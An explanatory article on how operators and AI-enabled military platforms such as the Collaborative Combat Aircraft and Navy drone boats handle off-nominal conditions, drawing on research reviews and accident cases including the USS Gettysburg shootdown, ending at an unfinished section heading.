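# Human-machine teaming with AI-enabled military platforms when conditions are off-nominal

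## Human-machine teams and off-nominal conditions

In human-machine teaming, people and machines do different, interdependent parts of one task. In the armed forces, the machine is often an AI-enabled platform, meaning a vehicle, vessel, aircraft or weapon system whose software chooses some of its actions, often using components trained on data. The operator directs or supervises the platform from a cockpit, a ship or a ground station. Every platform has design limits, also called its operational design domain, which are the conditions its makers designed, trained and tested it for. It is hard to stay within these limits in war because parts break, the weather worsens, an enemy jams the radio, and the software sometimes misinterprets sensor data. The operator then has to work out what has happened and whether to step in, often within seconds and with little information beyond what the platform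 reports.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

A current example is the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies beside crewed fighters, extends their sensors and weapons, and takes on risks that would otherwise fall to pilots. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). (Prototypes have a Y before the designation.) Air Force Secretary Troy Meink spoke then of buying more than 150 by the end of the decade, on the way to a fleet of roughly 1,000. Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) reported that by September he was calling the two aircraft Vengeance and Fury and aiming for at least 500 in service by 2032. The goal depends on Congress, which had not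 yet approved the money for the first purchases when MeriTalk's *Air Force Plans to Field 1,000 Autonomous Aircraft by 2032* appeared.

The software comes from a separate competition. Six companies hold places in a six-year pool, and the Air Force plans to name one primary supplier for the first batch of aircraft by summer 2027. A government-owned architecture allows the Air Force to move software from one airframe to another. The choice of software may matter more to operators than the airframe, because two aircraft that look identical from the cockpit could respond differently to the same unexpected event.

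An F-22 pilot first directed a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) from the cockpit in early October 2026. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes how the pilot gave high-level directives to a prototype Fury, whose onboard software interpreted them and flew the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown alongside CCAs that summer, but their pilots did not control the drones, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). However, an F-22 pilot had already commanded a stand-in drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, in a demonstration that *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (Air Force Times, 2026) covered in February.

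The Air Force has not disclosed the manoeuvres or simulated tasks of the October flight, or any details of the software, according to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anything went wrong or whether the testers tried to cause failures. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* reports that the Air Force still has to find out how the aircraft performs under electronic interference and without a working link to the pilot.

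As of early December 2026, the programme was expected to enter service around the end of the decade, with F-22 pilots as the first airborne controllers and the number of aircraft per pilot still unclear (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Weapons remain under human control, at least in tests. When a Fury fired a missile at a simulated target in July, the U.S. Air Force stressed that it had retained human oversight of the release.

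### How teaming differs from remote control and from an autopilot

Under remote control, the operator commands every movement. On the October flight, the F-22 pilot instead gave broad instructions and left the flying to the software. An autopilot also does the flying, but to values the pilot has set, such as a heading and an altitude. The pilot then sets the goals, watches whether the system is doing as desired, and intervenes when it is not, which engineers call supervisory control.

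A team adds interdependence. The standard treatment for military purposes is *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by the National Academies that the Air Force Research Laboratory requested. Under its definition, an AI system must be capable of interdependent work and have a degree of autonomy in carrying out its part to count as a member of a team. A soldier's rifle, helmet and map don't meet these conditions, however heavily the soldier relies on them. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) does if, for example, it searches ahead with its radar while a pilot plans an attack on whatever the radar finds, because neither half of that task is worth much without the other.

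The committee also took up three tenets from work at NASA. The operator and machine should communicate in both directions about goals and reasons. The machine should be transparent about its intentions, reasons and expected results. The operator should have an interface for reassigning functions during the mission. The October flight appears to meet these tenets only in part, because the published accounts describe what the pilot sent to the aircraft but hardly mention what came back. The February demonstration looks closer to a team in this respect, because the MQ-20 and the F-22 exchanged tactical messages in a continuous loop.

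Some researchers reject the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that it may mislead users about what a machine can do, and he preferred terms such as "supertools" and "tele-bots", which make clear that the human is in control. The National Academies committee conceded that current AI systems fell well short of good teammates, but it kept the word because it leads designers to consider coordination and mutual back-up. The committee said that teammates need not be equals and that the human should have authority over the machine, for ethical and practical reasons.

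Shneiderman's worry is most justified when something goes wrong, because an operator who thinks of the platform as a teammate may wait for a warning that no engineer built into it. This risk is a reason to use the word "teammate" carefully but hardly a reason to drop it, since the operator and platform depend on each other whatever the relationship is called.

Definitions of "human-machine teaming" also vary in breadth. The Atlantic Council (2023), a Washington think tank, also applies the term to AI agents that have no physical form. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review, reserves "teaming" for maximally interdependent collaboration with an element of social bonding. Few people would require social bonding between a fighter pilot and a drone, and interdependence is the part of the definition that matters for platforms.

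### Six kinds of off-nominal condition

In aerospace, a nominal value is the one given in the plan or on the drawing, and anything that departs from it is off-nominal. A rocket launch, for example, is nominal when its readings match the plan. Aviation researchers also use "off-nominal" for events outside routine operations, although flight manuals tend to prefer "abnormal" or "non-normal". For a team of operator and platform, a condition is off-nominal when it lies outside normal expectations, whether because of a fault, the environment, an adversary or a misjudgement by the platform. The term therefore covers more than failures, and far more than emergencies.

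Spaceflight also offers an early example of a machine that responds to such conditions by itself. When certain readings on board a spacecraft go wrong, its software can put it into "safe mode", which reduces activity to protect essential functions. The National Academies committee used this as its example of high autonomy. Safe mode is autonomous because the spacecraft can enter it without an order, not because the software is sophisticated.

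An off-nominal condition can still fall within a platform's design limits, because designers anticipate many problems. For example, many drones follow a stored routine when the radio link breaks, such as circling or flying home. If the makers have tested that routine, the break is off-nominal but well within the limits. Conditions that nobody foresaw are harder to handle because neither the software nor the operator's checklist covers them.

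The table sorts off-nominal conditions by what has changed. The examples are all invented and involve a CCA patrolling ahead of an F-22.

| Kind | What has changed | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform fault | A part of the platform | A fuel pump loses pressure, and the aircraft can no longer reach full speed. |
| Unfamiliar environment | The surroundings | Haze over a warm sea blurs the infrared images; the software's training images came from a desert. |
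| Lost link | The communication between operator and platform | The aircraft descends behind a ridge and receives no orders for 40 seconds. |
| Deception by an adversary | The signals that reach the sensors | A ground transmitter imitates navigation satellites; the aircraft drifts off course while reporting the correct position. |
| Misjudgement by the autonomy | The software's conclusion | With good images and healthy sensors, the software classifies an airliner as a bomber. |
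| Correct but unexpected behaviour | Only the gap between the behaviour and the operator's expectation | The aircraft turns away to stay out of range of a radar that the pilot has not noticed. |

Faults and broken links have affected uncrewed aircraft from the start. The other four kinds of off-nominal condition arise more from software that makes choices, and the National Academies committee described the weaknesses behind them. It called AI brittle, meaning that a system performs well only in situations its programming or training data cover, and may over-generalise from its training when it meets a new class of situation. Object recognition also remained unreliable in "noisy" surroundings. Adversaries could seek out and exploit both weaknesses.

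When automation behaves correctly but unexpectedly, the cause is people's wrong expectations of what it will do. Automation is often so complex that even people with long experience of it do not fully understand how it works. The committee's evidence on this point comes largely from older automation, but learned software is no easier to predict.

Several of these conditions can look the same to an operator. A CCA that turns without an order might have a jammed control surface, a false position, a wrong classification or a good reason to turn. If the pilot overrides a sound manoeuvre, the aircraft may fly into the radar coverage it was avoiding. But a deceived aircraft will keep flying in the wrong direction, while reporting no fault, unless the pilot intervenes. The kinds can also combine, as when an enemy jams the radio and causes a lost link, or paints a decoy well enough to cause a misjudgement.

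### From changed conditions to changed trust

Most off-nominal episodes follow the same steps, though any step may fail. Conditions change, the platform detects the change or the operator notices it, and information passes between them. The operator decides what to do, control stays where it is or shifts, and the operator's trust changes afterwards. The following example uses the haze over the sea, again with invented figures.

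The CCA enters the haze at 450 knots. Nothing in the F-22's cockpit has changed, so the pilot has no reason to look up from other work. A run-time monitor is software that checks a platform's inputs or behaviour during operation and raises an alert or switches to a safe action. If the CCA carries one, the monitor may detect after 20 seconds that the images no longer resemble the training images. Without a monitor, detection depends on the pilot. The National Academies committee summarised decades of research on the "out-of-the-loop" problem, which shows that people who oversee automation are slower to notice a problem, and then slower to understand it, than people who do the task by hand. Their response is worst the first time a previously reliable system fails, which researchers call the first-failure effect.

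Suppose the warning then takes 5 seconds to appear on the pilot's display, and the pilot reads it 15 seconds later. If it said only "sensor degraded", the pilot would not know whether the aircraft was still searching, had turned for home or was about to act on a doubtful identification. The pilot needs mode awareness, which means knowing which control mode the platform is in and what it will do next. If the link were lost, the message would not reach the pilot at all.

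The pilot then takes 15 seconds to decide. At this point, the operator's trust in the platform, which is an attitude, can differ from reliance, which is what the operator does: let the platform act, check it or override it. A pilot with doubts may rely on the CCA anyway because there is no time for anything else, and a pilot who trusts it may still check one identification because a mistake would be serious. The operator's judgement is also less independent than it looks, because people overseeing an automated system are more likely to make an error when the system's recommendation contains the same error.

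A handoff is any transfer of control between operator and platform, or between operators. A takeover is a handoff in which a human takes control from the platform. Here the pilot might take over target identification and leave the flying to the software. By then, the aircraft has flown for 55 seconds since it entered the haze, covering nearly seven nautical miles at 450 knots.

After the flight, the pilot trusts the CCA less. Trust calibration means matching an operator's trust to how reliable the platform is in the present conditions. The pilot is better calibrated than before if the new distrust is limited to infrared identification in haze, but may be worse calibrated if it extends to the aircraft in all conditions. The pilot brings this changed level of trust to the next episode.

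### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies committee thought that a human and an AI system together would outperform either alone, as is commonly assumed, only if people can understand and predict the system's behaviour, develop appropriate trust in it, make accurate decisions based on its input, and control it in time. Off-nominal conditions put all four at risk, and the committee found the research on them inadequate. It set out 57 research objectives and sorted them into near-, middle- and far-term priorities, with the far term extending up to fifteen years ahead.

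Several of the gaps concern failure and unexpected events. Existing models described the components of good teamwork, but none could predict how a given team would perform. The National Academies committee wanted predictive models that cover both routine and failure conditions, including events outside an AI system's training data. It also asked for simulated training in which instructors can introduce disturbances, rare cases and novel events, and for testing methods that look for an AI system's blind spots.

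Two of the measures it proposed are simple enough to write down. One compares the time that the AI system needs to resolve its uncertainty about the situation, its role or the plan with the time available for the decision:

uncertainty ratio = time to resolve uncertainty ÷ time available

The committee wanted this ratio far below 1. If the CCA's software needs 30 seconds to settle whether an object is a threat and the pilot has 40 seconds to decide (both figures invented), the ratio is 0.75. The software would finish in time, strictly speaking, and the pilot would have 10 seconds left to think. The other measure is the over-promise rate:

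over-promise rate = situations in which performance falls short of expectations ÷ all relevant situations

Engineers can lower this rate by improving the system, and instructors can lower it by teaching operators to expect less of the system. The measure has a weakness in off-nominal conditions because someone must first list the relevant situations, and may leave out the most harmful ones.

The committee, which did its work in 2021, judged that AI would remain inadequate in most novel situations "for the foreseeable future". AI systems have advanced a great deal since then, so this judgement is more dated than its others. The committee itself expected its list of limitations to change. Its findings about people rest on decades of experiments and do not depend on the state of the software.

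Later reviews mostly agree about the gaps, though they sometimes use different terms. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies with human participants, published between 2007 and 2024, and judged adaptability to unforeseen challenges "often underexamined". Their sample came from research on human-computer interaction, so it offers little evidence about military practice. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) criticises existing frameworks for setting the platform's level of autonomy in advance and not adjusting it when conditions change.

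A second point of agreement is that the experiments are often unrealistic. According to *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), research on AI adaptability and levels of autonomy often relies on questionnaires about hypothetical situations. Other researchers run Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the machine. These studies are cheap and safe, and they let researchers test a platform that nobody has built yet, but a person acting as a machine is unlikely to fail the way software does.

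The most recent of these reviews, *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), covers 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025. It found that research had shifted since 2020 from controlled demonstrations towards applied, higher-stakes settings, so the field has moved partway towards what the committee wanted. It still found the evidence scattered and called for studies that follow teams over time in real-world settings. Researchers had most often examined performance, trust, explainability, decision-making and team processes; response to failure is not among these as a separate subject. The review did not grade the quality of individual studies, so its counts show what researchers have studied but not how well.

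Lou (2025), in *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming*, identified two gaps: the difficulty of aligning AI agents with human values and objectives, and the failure to use AI as a genuine team member. The National Academies committee would worry less about the second gap than about the opposite error, giving a system a larger role than it can fill when conditions become off-nominal.

There is some direct evidence that human-machine teams fall behind all-human teams when something unexpected happens. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* draws on aviation research in which teams with a synthetic member scored lower than all-human teams on coordinated awareness of the situation. The paper attributes the difference to the synthetic member's lack of anticipation and coordination, especially during unexpected events, and adds that such teams also struggle to reorganise when a challenge is new. The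 comparison rests on very few studies, and a newer synthetic teammate might do better. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) offers a method for finding such failures earlier, by tracing them through the interactions between human and autonomous components while a system is still being designed, but its lenses for human factors and resilience have yet to be developed.

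## Accidents with automated and autonomous military systems

Accidents provide evidence that simulator studies cannot, because nobody planned the failure and the operators were busy with something else when it happened. But armed forces publish little about what goes wrong with uncrewed vehicles, and much of what outsiders know about the US Navy's drone boats comes from journalists citing unnamed sources. The Navy did publish its investigation into how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet in 2024, but it redacted many of the conclusions.

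Three of the six cases below involve AI-enabled drone boats, whose software could choose their course and speed. The Patriot missile battery and the Gettysburg's Aegis combat system were only automated. Their software tracked aircraft and helped classify them using rules engineers had written, and the crews could hold fire. The jet that crashed in April 2026 was an AI-enabled platform, but the part that failed was its autopilot, which is ordinary automation. None of the published findings attributes any of these accidents to a learned component, such as an image classifier.

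### The drone boat that capsized its towboat

On the afternoon of 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the uncrewed boat accelerated past it and capsized it. The captain of the support boat fell into the water but escaped serious injury. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command (NAVWAR) said a preliminary investigation indicated that the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned its engine on. The participants held a safety stand-down, and NAVWAR said they were adding safety procedures. Its spokespeople did not answer a follow-up question about whether the inadvertent command came from a human or a technical malfunction, and declined to confirm the type of boat.

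Katrina Manson gives a much fuller account in a passage from her book *Project Maven*, reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). The drone was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat from BlackSea Technologies. The GARCs in the test used autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril, and this one ran the L3Harris version. The crews began the tow with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. The plan was to enable autonomy only when the boats were well out to sea.

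The autonomy mode came on in the harbour anyway. In that mode, the software had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, which is impossible on a short towline. The drone sped up, slowed down and swung in arcs across the front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. Still attached to the towline, the drone then turned back and approached fast. Another captain put his own vessel between the drone and the man in the water, and a third towboat picked the man up, three minutes after the drone first moved. The Navy credited emergency responders with the rescue. The 80-metre rule explains why the drone moved to get away but not why it returned, and Manson writes that the reasons remain unclear.

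The towboat captain could see the drone moving but had no way to take control of it. It moved because an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled a safety lock meant to keep the drone from switching into autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company.

Manson's account doesn't explain how the boat entered autonomy mode. Removing a lock allows the change but does not cause it, and she writes only that the mode had "somehow turned on". In the Navy's version, a command started the engine, which could be the same message or another one. Reuters reported a possible explanation in August 2025, in an article Dawn published as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). A person with direct knowledge said that human error had combined with software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems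 and the external autonomy software. That would help explain how a drone changed mode without anyone intending it, but the person was anonymous and was describing two accidents at once.

The accounts also point to different remedies. If the problem was a stray command, the Navy needs to prevent such commands, but in Manson's account the design was also at fault because one message from the dock could remove the lock and the man closest to the danger could not stop the boat. The engineers added a physical button to the drones to block accidental commands. They also made the boats display their current mode prominently, which suggests that crews had found it hard to tell which mode a boat was in. As Manson describes them, neither change would let a towboat captain take over a drone that had already started to move.

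The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026) lists the capsizing as an AI incident. This label fits the boat better than it fits the cause, because the software chose the boat's movements but the accident began with a person on the dock and an ordinary remote command. The software may even have followed its distance rule correctly at first, in a situation its designers had meant to exclude.

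### Drone boats that stopped in the water

During an exercise in May 2025, a month before the capsizing, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them dead in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels. Navy personnel worked overnight to tow them ashore and finished at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) revealed the episode in November, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints the passage. The newspaper put the number of idled boats at more than a dozen, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*.

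The operators easily noticed this failure but apparently could not correct it remotely. Neither the Navy nor Anduril has publicly explained which inputs the software rejected, or why. Idling looks like fail-safe behaviour, a default that designers choose because it should do no harm. It is probably harmless for one boat in open water, but a dozen boats drifting at night among other vessels are more dangerous, and tests on single boats may not reveal this.

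The Navy said that the exercise was handled safely. But four sailors complained of safety and security violations in a routine follow-up report, which the newspaper saw, and wrote that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately.

Anduril replied that failure is part of its method. According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company acknowledged that crews had towed several boats to shore because of a software fault, which it said it fixed before testing resumed. It argued that large exercises are the right place for problems to surface because they combine systems built on different assumptions. It also said the reported failures were a tiny fraction of its thousands of tests and that the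 stories came from competitors. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that this is what happens to a company that disrupts an industry.

The argument about exercises is good, since a fault does much less harm in a test than in a war. But it does not address the complaint of the sailors, who were not competitors and who objected to what the company had told the military about its software as well as to the fault itself. The number of successful tests is also weak evidence, because most of them presumably did not involve launching dozens of boats at once.

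In July 2025, a stopped boat again led to an accident. A drone boat stalled unexpectedly during another Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the stalled one on its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies BlackSea and Saronic. This was apparently the first high-profile case of an accidental collision between two drone vessels, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). In the video, as the article describes it, the moving boat approaches at high speed and rides up after hitting a wave.

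The officials knew about the stalled boat because they were working on it. Public accounts do not establish whether anyone was watching the moving boat or could have stopped it. Its software may have failed to detect the stalled boat, or may have detected it and responded badly. The moving boat may also have been carrying out a human order. The anonymous source blamed software and human error for both this collision and the June capsizing, but that explanation is too general to distinguish between these possibilities. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment.

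After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, according to two people who spoke to Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn. The pause is not a finding of fault, and the Pentagon did not respond to questions about it. According to a U.S. Navy fact file, autonomy software for the GARC comes from both government and industry, so a boat's builder may not have supplied the software that steers it. This makes faults harder to trace, because when such a boat stops, the operator has to consider at least two systems and the connection between them as possible causes.

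### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the friendly-fire cases, the weapons went where their crews directed them, but the crews had misidentified the targets. Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, tracks incoming objects and classifies them partly by how they fly. On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait. The US Army battery guarding the base classified them as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars such as the battery's own. The battery fired in self-defence, destroying the second jet and killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot missile brought down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

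*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) summarises two inquiries into the loss of the Tornado. The American board concluded that the jet's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system was probably not working. IFF equipment sends a radio challenge, and friendly aircraft send back a coded reply. A valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves little, because the aircraft may be an enemy, its transponder may be broken, or the equipment that sent the challenge may be faulty.

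The Royal Air Force also criticised the criteria by which Patriot recognised anti-radiation missiles, the rules for opening fire and the crew's training. Nobody expected an anti-radiation missile in that region. If the crew had paused, the system might have corrected its classification, or the crew might have checked the track by other means. But the crew's training had not encouraged pausing, and the crew lacked the communications equipment to see the wider air picture. A Patriot platoon leader quoted by Shukla complained that unrealistic practice battles teach crews only to react.

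A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), later reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report is classified. According to SpaceNews, the published summary stated that the military had given the systems too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets. "Autonomy" here refers to automatic functions that handled much of the target selection; the software did not use machine learning. The panel also found that combat identification performed poorly and that the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

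A larger role for people helps if they know something the machine does not, or have time to find out. A Patriot crew that sees only its own battery's radar has little basis for overruling the battery's classification. The panel's criticism of inadequate data-sharing may therefore matter as much as its better-known criticism of autonomy. Two decades later, a US Navy crew with far more data-sharing equipment decided for itself to fire and made a similar mistake.

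### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg was responsible for air and missile defence in the group of ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. It had three electronic aids for recognising a friendly jet: Mode 5, a modern encrypted form of identification friend or foe (IFF); Link 16, a data network over which ships and aircraft report their positions and identities; and the Cooperative Engagement Capability, which shares radar tracks between them.

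All three had known problems when the ship deployed, according to Shukla. In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day, when there should have been none. In the five hours before the shootdown, IFF failed five times and the crew reset it each time. Nobody reported these failures up the chain of command, although the ship had standing orders to keep IFF fully operable.

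IFF should also have been able to prevent the launch. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains that the ship automatically challenges the target before any missile launch, and a valid Mode 5 reply blocks the shot. If no reply gets through, the ship treats a friendly jet as unidentified, and under the warning in force that night the ships were to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly. A fault in the identification system therefore made the crew more likely to fire.

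The strike group attacked Houthi targets in Yemen on the evening of 21 December, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected. (Times are in Coordinated Universal Time; it was already 22 December in the Red Sea when the cruiser fired.) The Link 16 data link was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00, Marine Corps Times reported. While the jets were returning to the carrier, a new watch took over in the Combat Information Center, the room from which the crew directs combat. The new operators did not know that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025).

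Other sources of information were also failing. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagement. An early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. They had little reason to think otherwise, because the ship had only a couple of printed slides from the mission briefing, which did not include the plan for the defensive fighters.

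At 23:23 the cruiser Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks, which were Super Hornets returning to the Truman after refuelling other jets. They appeared as unknown on the operators' screens, and the cruiser's crew mistook the leading jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. According to Shukla's timeline, the ship fired about a minute later and again about 40 seconds after that. The two men in the leading jet at first assumed the missile was meant for a Houthi weapon, but they ejected before it struck. The crew of the other jet used their afterburners and watched the second missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

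Several people had information that could have stopped the launch, if Eyer's account is right. One operator had received a valid IFF reply from the jet, but the radar then lost the jet when the ship reduced its coverage for the helicopter, and the crew misidentified it as a missile when it reappeared. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button rather than speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer system. Someone on the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through the noise. Eyer wrote before the Navy released its investigation and relied on unnamed sources, so these details are less certain than the official findings. The official account does include cease-fire calls that the crew ignored or did not hear.

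The strike group's commanders could also have intervened. The group used "command by negation", in which a subordinate acts on the commander's general intent unless a superior forbids it. After the first report of the engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet, because the launches were 40 seconds apart. Shukla argues that this form of command suits forces whose systems all work and who can see the battlefield clearly, and that commanders who knew of faults in IFF and the data links should have imposed tighter control. The argument is persuasive, but nobody had told the strike group how bad the cruiser's IFF was.

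The investigators held the Gettysburg's commanding officer chiefly responsible. They called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. They also found that he had lost situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Crew members throughout the chain of command had failed to voice concerns and had relied too heavily on the ship's technology, a tendency researchers study as complacency. The public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors: too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45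 days before the shootdown.

The criticism of over-reliance is a little unfair to the operators who had just come on watch, because nobody had told them that IFF was faulty. Navy officials later acknowledged that the IFF software problem was not confined to one cruiser. This supports part of Eyer's account, that the ship had received software with serious faults and no warning of them. A better-informed watch might still have fired, but it would have had a reason to treat an unknown track as a possible friend.

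By December 2025, the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system and had started 15 training initiatives. It replaced the ship's captain in January 2025. Marine Corps Times reports that he was relieved of his post, while The Washington Times reports that he had finished a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not published any penalties. The accident had already changed how people in the strike group saw one another. Flight operations fell sharply, and the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be working to prevent another accident. Details of their experience appeared on social media months before the official findings came out.

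### The YFQ-42A crash of April 2026

A YFQ-42A, General Atomics' prototype Collaborative Combat Aircraft, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the company's safety review traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Engineers changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the changes after a joint review with the Air Force, and flights resumed on 21 May.

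The autopilot was a new design. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, describes it as a non-linear inversion autopilot. Such a controller contains a mathematical model of the aircraft and works backwards from the motion it wants to the control movements that should produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, the control movements will be wrong as well. For a given amount of lift, an error in the centre of gravity produces a turning force that the autopilot does not expect:

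unexpected pitching moment = lift × error in the position of the centre of gravity

If the lift is 60,000 newtons and the error is 10 centimetres (both figures are invented), the unexpected moment is 6,000 newton-metres. The autopilot can correct some of this as it senses the aircraft's response, but it has little time to do so near the ground. General Atomics has not published how large the actual error was or exactly how it led to the crash.

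Neither the company's statement nor Trimble's interview with its president, David Alexander, mentions any action by an operator. An operator probably could not have saved the aircraft, because the failure came soon after take-off, when there was little height in which to recover, and a remote operator's commands would normally go through the faulty autopilot. This is an inference, since no sequence of events has been published. The crash is a useful contrast to the other cases because better displays or training for operators would probably not have prevented it.

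Alexander said that the company's standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties, on drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The crashed jet's new autopilot had flown about 43. Even if none of those flights had failed, the failure rate could still have been as high as about 7 per cent per flight, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Anyone who trusted the new jet as much as the older drones would therefore have trusted it too much.

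### The step that broke in each case

The table shows which step failed in each accident: detection, information, decision or control. Most of the accidents involved more than one failed step, so the table lists the one that best explains why the people involved could not prevent the accident.

| Case | System | Step that broke | Reported response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, March 2003 | Automated | Detection: the battery classified a friendly jet as a missile, and the crew had no wider picture against which to check it. | A review called for a greater human role in choosing targets. |
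| USS Gettysburg, December 2024 | Automated | Information: warnings about the faulty IFF did not reach the operators on watch. | Software corrections and new training |
| Idled drone boats, May 2025 | AI-enabled | Control: the boats rejected their inputs, and crews had to tow them in. | Anduril fixed a software fault. |
| Capsized towboat, June 2025 | AI-enabled | Control: the drone entered autonomy mode unintentionally, and the towboat captain could not take over. | A physical button and a clearer mode display |
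| Drone-boat collision, July 2025 | AI-enabled | Not established: the moving boat may not have detected the stalled one, or nobody stopped it in time. | The Pentagon paused a software contract. |
| YFQ-42A crash, April 2026 | AI-enabled platform; the autopilot that failed was automated | Detection: the autopilot used the wrong weight and balance, probably leaving no time for an operator to act. | Software changes and a joint safety review |

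## Why operators miss failures

The Navy's investigators found that the Gettysburg's crew had relied too heavily on the ship's technology. Four decades earlier, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) had explained in *Ironies of Automation* how people come to do this. She argued that automation leaves people with the hardest parts of a job and takes away the practice they need to do them.

### Bainbridge's argument

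Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, often including the handling of abnormal conditions. The operator also has to monitor the automation. Bainbridge made this argument mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. But physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been monitoring the automation may handle the plant like a beginner when taking over after a failure. That operator may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

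Operators who suddenly have to take over and act at once also have very little information about the current situation. Operators who ran plants by hand, by contrast, might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

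Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a drone's control surface is slowly jamming and the autopilot applies more and more opposite rudder. The drone flies straight until the rudder reaches its limit, and then it turns without warning. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Her paper argued from earlier studies and reported no new experiment. The half-hour limit applies to dull tasks, whereas a fighter pilot directing a CCA is more likely to miss a failure because he or she is busy with something else. The rest of the argument has held up well. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) revisits it and adds that the variability of human behaviour is an asset, because few of the usual human-factors remedies would work without it.

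### How often pilots miss off-nominal events

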